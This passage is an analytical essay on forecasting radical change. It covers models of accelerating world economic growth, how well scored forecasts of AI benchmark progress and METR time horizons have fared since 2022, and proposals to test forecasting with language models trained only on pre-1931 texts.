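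Hanson checked both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-mode version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version forecast 22-fold. Because industry was well under way by 1900, this tests whether the method can extend a mode that has already begun, but provides little evidence about whether it can predict a new one.

Output has grown more slowly since he wrote than his preferred version implied. That version put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5 percent a year. By a rough calculation, it implied that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled.

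In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also predicted that growth had sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. As support, he cited evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that farming villages had roots in settlements 20,000 years old. However, a gradual transition to farming fits continuous acceleration at least as well as it fits a sequence of growth modes.

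### How accelerating growth reaches infinity

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the whole record with a single feedback between population and technology. Using an idea does not use it up, so a larger population produces more ideas that everybody can use. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, and those people had more ideas. Kremer's model therefore predicts that the population growth rate is proportional to population size. He also found that among societies isolated from each other, those that started with more people later had faster technological change. This finding supports the mechanism without relying on the world totals.

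Suppose a population takes 1,000 years to double. It is then twice as large and grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000 years

The doubling times never add up to more than 2,000 years, however many doublings there are, so the population becomes infinite 2,000 years after the start. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling would take 1,000 years and the population would never become infinite.

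In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half as people had fewer children.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to output instead, because output had not slowed as much. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology. If people double the first three, output doubles. If they also double technology, output doubles again, to four units. They can then invest four times as much, which triples every input and raises output from 4 to 36. A generation later it is 1,764. Output that grows in steps like these never reaches infinity,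 but it soon becomes absurdly large.

### What the random term adds

Roodman's model is, informally:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s sets the overall speed, and δ is a constant rate of gain or loss. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is steady, and if B is 1, it is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. If B is above 0, output can go to infinity.

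In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, Roodman (2020) estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. These doubling times also add up to a finite total.

The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Their effects last because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterwards. When Roodman simulated 20 histories from 10,000 BC, one reached infinity by 3000 BC and others had not by AD 5000. The random term therefore gives a range of outcomes for every date, and the actual record can fall inside or outside it.

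Roodman had also hoped that randomness would make infinite output avoidable. But starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never reaches infinity, and a median date of 2047 for when it does. He treats this as a sign that the model has left something out, such as the time people need to adopt inventions or the limits of natural resources, rather than as a literal forecast. When he added resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

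### The test on the Industrial Revolution

Roodman tested the model on past data. For each of 14 observations from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model to the earlier data, simulated 10,000 paths up to the observation's date, and calculated the actual figure's percentile among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from lowest to highest, and one high percentile would not make the next more likely to be high.

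When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its forecast. That alone is only mildly surprising, but output in 1870 and 1913 also fell above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those forecasts included the earlier growth. If the model were right, the chance of all three landing above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past.

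The errors then changed direction, and all four observations from 1990 to 2019 were lower than the model predicted. In a related check that fitted the model to the whole record, the observations had declined steadily relative to the predictions since 1960. Roodman's figures show output growing by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by 3 to 4 percent in every decade since, but in his model the growth rate must keep rising as output rises. By a rough calculation, his final estimates imply growth of about 7 percent a year in 2019, twice the actual rate. Starting from the actual rate and keeping B at 0.55 would move the date when the model's output becomes infinite from 2047 to about 2071.

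The test lacks a baseline, but we can calculate one. Suppose somebody in 1700 expected the average growth since 1500 to continue, and somebody in 1970 expected the same of growth since 1913. The table compares their forecasts with Roodman's equation, run forward without shocks:

| Forecast | Output in 1820, from 1700 | Output in 2019, from 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | $0.50 trillion | $55 trillion |
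| Roodman's equation | $0.69 trillion | $190 trillion |
| Actual | $0.74 trillion | $74 trillion |

The steady-growth forecast was a third too low in the first case and a quarter too low in the second. The equation's forecast was very accurate in the first case but far too high in the second. Its good result for 1820 is not a fair backtest, because Roodman's final estimates of s and B already reflect the Industrial Revolution.

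The test also can't cover the transition to farming, because there are so few early observations that the fitting procedure often failed for dates before about 1500. The Industrial Revolution is therefore the only one of the two great transitions on which anyone has tested the model.

Dates of infinity provide another check, since some have already passed:

| Forecast | Data up to | Date of infinity |
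|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | About 1960 | 2026 |
| A curve Hanson fitted for comparison, output | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman's model with DeLong's output series | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman's model with his own output series | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman's model with his own output series | 2019 | 2047 |

Adding 19 more years of data moved Roodman's forecast date 16 years later, almost as much time as the new data covered. The date therefore deserves little trust, though growth could still accelerate later.

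### How much of the ancient data is guesswork?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts the early numbers that all these models use. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer and Roodman both rely on an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

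Researchers who estimate ancient output also have to guess how much each person produced. Roodman assumed $400 a year for everyone up to 10,000 BC. Between the few later dates with published estimates, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that Europeans grew richer after the Black Death. DeLong instead calculated ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he had found in data from the early 19th century to about the Second World War. In his estimates, income per person rises from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000. In estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison published later, it falls from $467 to $453.

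Hanson's hunting mode has a similar problem. He used an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BC, taken from a 1984 paper. Roodman noticed that multiplying the paper's figures for land area and population density gives 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so if it were correct, the population of hunters would not have grown steadily. The error may instead be in the density figure, but either way the estimate is weak evidence.

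A modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the evidence that growth accelerated between the two revolutions. On Roodman's figures, population grew from 168 million in AD 1 to 438 million in 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 600-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but it grew only 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If the population in AD 1 was really 50 percent higher, at 252 million, growth at the later rate would have been 40-fold over the previous 10,000 years, while actual growth would have been 63-fold. Growth would then seem to have slowed slightly. One database puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at plus or minus 75 percent, a range that includes an error of this size.

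Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. He argues that a single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

In the comments, Paul Christiano accepted that the figure for AD 1 was too unreliable to show acceleration. But he said that discarding it also removes evidence against acceleration, because growth in those centuries was slower than he would expect from his preferred model. He also argued that the better data since 1500 clearly show growth speeding up, and that a model with three separate modes needs more parameters to fit them. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same data.

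Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about historians' accounts of industrialization. Garfinkel listed many ways in which industrial societies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, schools and organized research. Christiano thought a long list counted against a sudden break, since there is no obvious reason for so many things to change at once. Garfinkel replied that one change can lead to another. In the historian Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, which together with cheap coal made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and those machines kept growth going.

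Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, even though any value above 0 can lead to infinity. Garfinkel agreed the criticism was valid. Garfinkel's range for B includes both 0 and values close to Roodman's 0.55, so it can't show whether B is above 0.

Roodman had also checked the effect of errors in his data. Lowering all the early figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, moved the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising them by the same factors moved it to 2043. So the date is not very sensitive to the general level of ancient output. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, whereas Garfinkel mainly worries that errors in particular figures could create or hide an acceleration.

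Other choices affected the results more. Across four versions of the data, the median date for infinity ranged from 2041 to 2073. With data from a million years ago, the model gave a 98 percent chance that the economy would never take off. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person instead of total output, the median date was around 6800 BC. He considers the model less suitable for income per person, because population and income affect each other, but the result also shows that the model can't explain why incomes stayed low for thousands of years before rising.

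In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems right for the record as a whole, though most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the last 500 years.

### Three forecasts from one series

Roodman contrasts his result with the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. That forecast is based on slower population growth, the end of rapid catch-up in poorer countries, and two centuries in which American income per person has grown about 1.7 percent a year.

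| Forecast | What stays the same | What it implies | Hardest part of the record to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | The recent growth rate | Output doubles every 28 years or more | The earlier increases in growth |
| Growth modes | The ratio between one mode and the next | A jump, probably within a century, to doubling in weeks | Slower growth since 2000 than Hanson's version implied |
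| Continuous acceleration | The relationship between size and growth | Explosive growth, with infinity in 2047 | The suddenness of industry and the slowdown since about 1970 |

Each forecast extends a pattern that has been fairly regular over part of the record. The data are not enough to choose between them because the most precise figures cover only the last two centuries, which contain no complete new transition. Roodman calls steady growth the inside view, but expecting the next century's growth to resemble the last century's is also a prediction from past cases. He advises against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously.

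People who agree that growth rates jump can still get very different forecasts because, as a reader of Garfinkel's post noted, jumps might come at a certain rate per year or per doubling of output. A rough calculation assumes two jumps since 10,000 BC, over about 12,000 years and 15.5 doublings. At a constant rate per year, the chance of another jump in the next century is about 2 percent. At a constant rate per doubling, it is about 48 percent if output grows as fast as it did in the 2010s. Two jumps are far too few to determine which unit is right.

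The practical disagreement is smaller than the argument about data suggests. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps would justify a probability above 50 percent of at least one more, though he sets no deadline. Christiano's conclusion from the historical record is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers an important correction for anyone who assumes the future will resemble the recent past. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that the choice of model still affects what to expect in the meantime, since growth within the current mode should be slower than continuous acceleration would imply.

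Roodman's technical paper reappeared online in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019. The main recent challenge comes from research on productivity, the output people get from given amounts of labor and capital. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts over time rather than equal percentages, so its percentage growth slows. They report that assuming this pattern also gives useful long-range forecasts, unlike assuming exponential growth.

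An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that the amount added to productivity each year became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These breaks are 180 and 100 years apart. If the gaps had kept shrinking in the same proportion, another break would have come in the mid-1980s, but Philippon reports none. The studies concern productivity, so they don't directly test a model of total output, but they weaken the case that growth naturally accelerates between breaks.

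### Does explaining a transition remove the reason to extrapolate?

In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong rejects extrapolating across the transitions. He argues that we already have decent explanations of human evolution, farming and industry, each based on causes specific to its time and place. If those explanations are right, the transitions are unrelated, and any similarity between their growth ratios is a coincidence. He asks whether newly discovered documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's view of how farming began or how future technology will develop.

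A reader answered that a large enough discovery might. The reader suggested that each transition may have happened because people found better ways to spread innovations, helped by denser populations in one case and the printing press in another. The reader also noted that historians have many theories of the Industrial Revolution and too little evidence to choose between them. Armstrong replied that events can share one feature without sharing others. For example, almost every successful innovation sells first to the rich and later to everyone else, but knowing this doesn't help predict its other features.

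Armstrong's argument is strong against Hanson's ratios, because Hanson suggests why faster growth modes might become possible as the economy grows, but not why each should be roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the last. The argument is weaker against Kremer, who offers a causal explanation that covers both farming and industry. The important question for Kremer's model is whether more output still leads to more people and more ideas.

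In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that one theory can explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150 years. Ideas once led to more output, and more output led to more people, but this second link weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, extra output could again increase the number of minds producing ideas, and growth might accelerate. We can't determine from past population and output whether AI can do that work.

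## Forecasts of AI progress made since 2022

Since 2022, several large surveys and a tournament have collected forecasts of how fast AI would improve, and some of their questions now have answers. These forecasts are the closest thing so far to a real test of forecasting radical change, because the forecasters recorded their probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes, and AI may turn out to be unprecedented.

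People who argue about AI use "outside view" for at least three practices: extending the trend in a benchmark (a standard set of problems for testing AI systems), assuming that little will change, and citing the long record of failed predictions of doom. Researchers have scored enough forecasts to test trend extension fairly well and, to some extent, the assumption of little change. None of the scored questions tests the argument from failed predictions of doom.

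### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It rewarded 169 people for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

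| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

To estimate roughly how surprising these averages are, we can treat each figure as the chance that forecasters gave to a result at least that good. If the forecasters were well calibrated and the questions were independent, four such figures would average 9.7 percent or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6 percent or less about one time in 25. But all four results depended on largely the same improvement in language models. If they amount to a single question, the chances are about one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters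 expected too little of AI, but four related results are too few to measure how large their bias was.

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

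The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Someone who had learned from the AI questions alone to trust forecasters who expect rapid change would have done worse on hydrogen. Databases of falling prices also tend to lack disappointing technologies such as hydrogen.

### What "no change" got right

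The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There is weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

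The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Its comparison pools AI questions with questions on other topics, and a rule can get the best overall score in such a comparison without predicting any of the important changes.

For example, suppose 34 of the 38 questions had asked about events that did not happen and four about events that did. A rule that gave every event a probability of zero would get an average Brier score of 4/38, or 0.105. A forecaster who gave every event a 25 percent chance would score 0.115. The rule would get the better (lower) score even though it had ruled out all four events that happened.

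"No change" must have done badly on the four AI results, since it predicts that AI systems will keep their 2022 scores and win no medals. The trend rule is harder to judge. The written benchmarks had earlier scores to extend, but no AI system had yet won an olympiad medal, so there was no trend from which to predict gold. The rules' overall success is therefore not evidence that they work for AI.

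### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

Experts in the tournament were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Agreement among the more accurate short-run forecasters might have given people a reason to trust one view, but these forecasters did not mostly share one.

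The institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero.

It is tempting to conclude that short-run skill has nothing to do with long-run judgment, or that people who worry about AI are just as good at forecasting as people who don't. The result is weak evidence for either claim, partly because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. Suppose that true forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of AI risk, and that a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects true skill. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then:

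0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would fail to detect this relationship about half the time. The quarter is a hypothetical figure, but many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so the scores may be an even poorer measure of skill at forecasting AI.

Even in a larger study, a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100 would show what accurate short-run forecasters believe, but not whether they are right. Treating their beliefs as better founded would require assuming that skill at forecasting three years ahead transfers to forecasting almost eighty years ahead, which is the question at issue.

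Short-run results may also fail to distinguish between long-run views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

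An example shows why such questions are hard to find. A skeptic might estimate a 0.12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by multiplying a 60 percent chance that very powerful AI arrives this century by a 0.2 percent chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If astonishing benchmark results convinced this skeptic that powerful AI was certain to arrive, the estimate would rise only to 0.2 percent, because the results don't bear on whether people will be able to control the AI. Moving from 0.12 to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

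### The AI Digest's predictions for 2025

The online publication AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. Most respondents found the survey through the Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and they expected more from AI than most people do. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

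The table gives the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, or the earlier record where o3 made no difference:

| Benchmark | Earlier best | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
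| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

All five forecasts were closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been, though on SWE-bench Verified the margin was small, with an error of about 7 percentage points instead of 9. The tournament's participants did worse against this baseline. But the five forecasts cover only one year, and people who expect rapid progress will look skilled in any year when progress is rapid.

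The respondents' written reasons show that causal arguments can mislead in both directions. On Cybench, some respondents did not extend the trend, arguing that the problems were very hard or that companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that the tasks suited the newest models, that companies were training specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly in this range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, yet the forecast was too high, which suggests that forecasters can identify the causes correctly and still misjudge how much they will add to a score.

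Respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in computer security, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time.

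The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

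The respondents who underestimated how fast customers would pay for AI also overestimated how fast the public would start to worry about it that year. About 0.4 percent of Americans had previously named computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. Respondents expected this share to reach 2 percent, but it reached about 0.6 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

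Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the tournament, too, neither side of the long-run disagreement made more accurate short-run forecasts. Epoch AI points out that people who expect the same scores can still disagree about the future, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work.

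### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel in 2025 to collect new AI forecasts every month from scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

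A reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about one time in 20. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the five-year error corresponds to a difference of about three programming problems.

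The panel also allows a direct comparison between a trend and human judgment. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of forecasts by AI systems and superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that AI systems trailed superforecasters by 0.020 on the Brier score and were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend suggested that they would catch up in late 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

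The panel expected slower progress than the straight-line extrapolation did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates for AI beating superforecasters as 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. In July 2026 the institute reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the superforecasters had last made forecasts for it in 2024 and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Parity is a slightly lower bar than beating them, but the extrapolation was still more accurate than the panel. This supports trend extrapolation, but only on one measure and over less than a year.

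The evidence on forecasters' accuracy doesn't extend to unusual questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how quickly the success of AI forecasters declines outside the traditional kind of question. This evidence is also missing for human forecasters.

### Extending METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the trend that people most often extrapolate. It estimates how long human experts take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert five hours, though the model itself may take a different amount of time.

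Some people had causal reasons to expect a jump in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and thought it might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before. The horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

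Extrapolating the trend was more accurate than predicting a jump, but extending it at the old rate would soon have produced large errors. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every 210 days grows 11-fold, while one that doubles every 135 days grows 42-fold. A forecaster who correctly expected exponential growth could therefore still be off by a factor of almost four.

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the trend to the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Because progress seemed to be speeding up, her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. METR later estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, had a horizon of about 12 hours.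 By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

That single estimate does not show that the trend had broken. Its 95 percent range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models. If the old doubling time of 210 days had continued, the horizon would have been about 6.4 hours, which is within the range, as is a horizon ten times as long.

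In April and May 2026, the expert panel forecast a stricter version of the measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The best model had reached 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about 216 days, almost exactly METR's long-run rate and much slower than the rate for 2025. At 135 days per doubling, the forecast would have been about 5.6 hours.

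On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen most of the way to the level the experts expected it to reach in eight months. The institute published this comparison in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The comparison covers only one question, so it does not give the panel a scored track record.

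By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. An exponential curve therefore remained a good description of progress into late 2026, but people who used the long-run rate mostly forecast too little progress.

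The exact horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because such an error multiplies every horizon by the same number, it would not change the growth rate. At a doubling time of 135 days, it would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. METR's data could also misstate the growth rate if the people it timed on harder tasks were more skilled.

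Equal percentage increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can hide changes in how fast AI is improving.

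### When AI speeds up the research behind the trend

In 2008 Yudkowsky objected to extending Moore's law past the point where much faster minds do the engineering. Something like that may now have begun. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

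Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this much acceleration from AI very unexpected. They belong to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of AI progress had been among the fastest. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50 percent chance that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. After METR's estimate, everyone in the group who made a forecast expected this to happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

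If METR is right, the benchmark trend is going through a structural break. Trend extrapolation's good record since 2022 comes almost entirely from a period when people did most of the AI research. The new 2027 forecast avoids this weakness by allowing for the change, but it depends on a model of how AI speeds up research, and nobody can score it yet.

### The record of failed doom predictions

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of the end of the world all failed. Taw similarly gave beliefs in the coming of a new world a success rate of zero. This argument relies on a reference class of past predictions rather than on a trend or an assumption of no change. The tournament, the survey and the panel did not test it, since a skeptic could have relied on it and still predicted every benchmark correctly.

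This class of predictions is also much weaker evidence of safety from human extinction than it looks, because nobody would be left to count a prediction of extinction that came true. Anyone who looks back will find a success rate of zero, whether the danger in each case was one in a million or one in ten. The record is more useful for smaller disasters, which leave survivors, and for judging individuals who keep predicting disaster by dates that pass uneventfully.

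The AI Digest survey comes closest to this subject because most of its respondents thought disaster quite likely. They still forecast benchmarks well, and they underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help with weapons. But that question was about what models could help people do, so it did not test whether respondents could forecast an actual attack.

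### From benchmark scores to social change

A forecast that AI will transform society depends on more than benchmark scores. For it to come true, models must also be able to do real work, organizations must adopt them, and the effects must add up to a large change. Someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about any of these, so even a perfect record of predicting scores would not test the larger forecast.

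RE-Bench was meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, and the survey's respondents predicted AI's score on it almost exactly. But Epoch AI points out that its tasks are unusually tidy. They give quick feedback and seldom require several jobs at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. METR's newer tasks show how much this can matter. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, but training them on judgment is much harder.

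The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey partly supports him, since its respondents forecast scores better than wider effects. But revenue, which is a measure of usefulness, grew faster than almost anyone expected. Revenue is still an imperfect measure of social change, because customers may pay for tools they are only trying out, and a few billion dollars more or less would hardly affect world economic output.

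The panel has asked directly how transformative AI will be, using a scale on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". In spring 2026, experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture or higher. Experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier had raised their estimates of AI's impact. These revisions show that people found the recent news impressive, but not whether their new estimates are more accurate than their old ones.

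Some of the tournament's questions about 2030 come closer to testing such views. They cover labor force participation in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and the share of American GDP from software and information services. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

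## Language models trained only on old texts

Forecasts about 2030 or 2100 will take years to score. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed avoiding the wait by training language models only on old texts. A language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. If every document dates from before 1931, the model has no hindsight about the Second World War or the computer. Researchers can ask it what will happen by 1950 and score the answer at once.

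Evans also suggests using a model trained on no text written after 2019. Researchers could ask it whether there would be a pandemic. They could also give it the first reports of COVID-19 and ask about the next six months, which human forecasters often misjudged. The two questions test different skills, since a forecaster may fail to foresee a structural break and still forecast well once it has begun.

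### talkie's first test

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model of this kind they knew of when they released it in April. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works from before then.

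For a first test of talkie's view of the future, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how improbable the model found each one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability P of the whole sentence. The model's surprise, in bits per byte, is:

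−log₂(P) / length of the sentence in bytes

A byte is about one character of English. Average surprise rose after the cutoff, most of all for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

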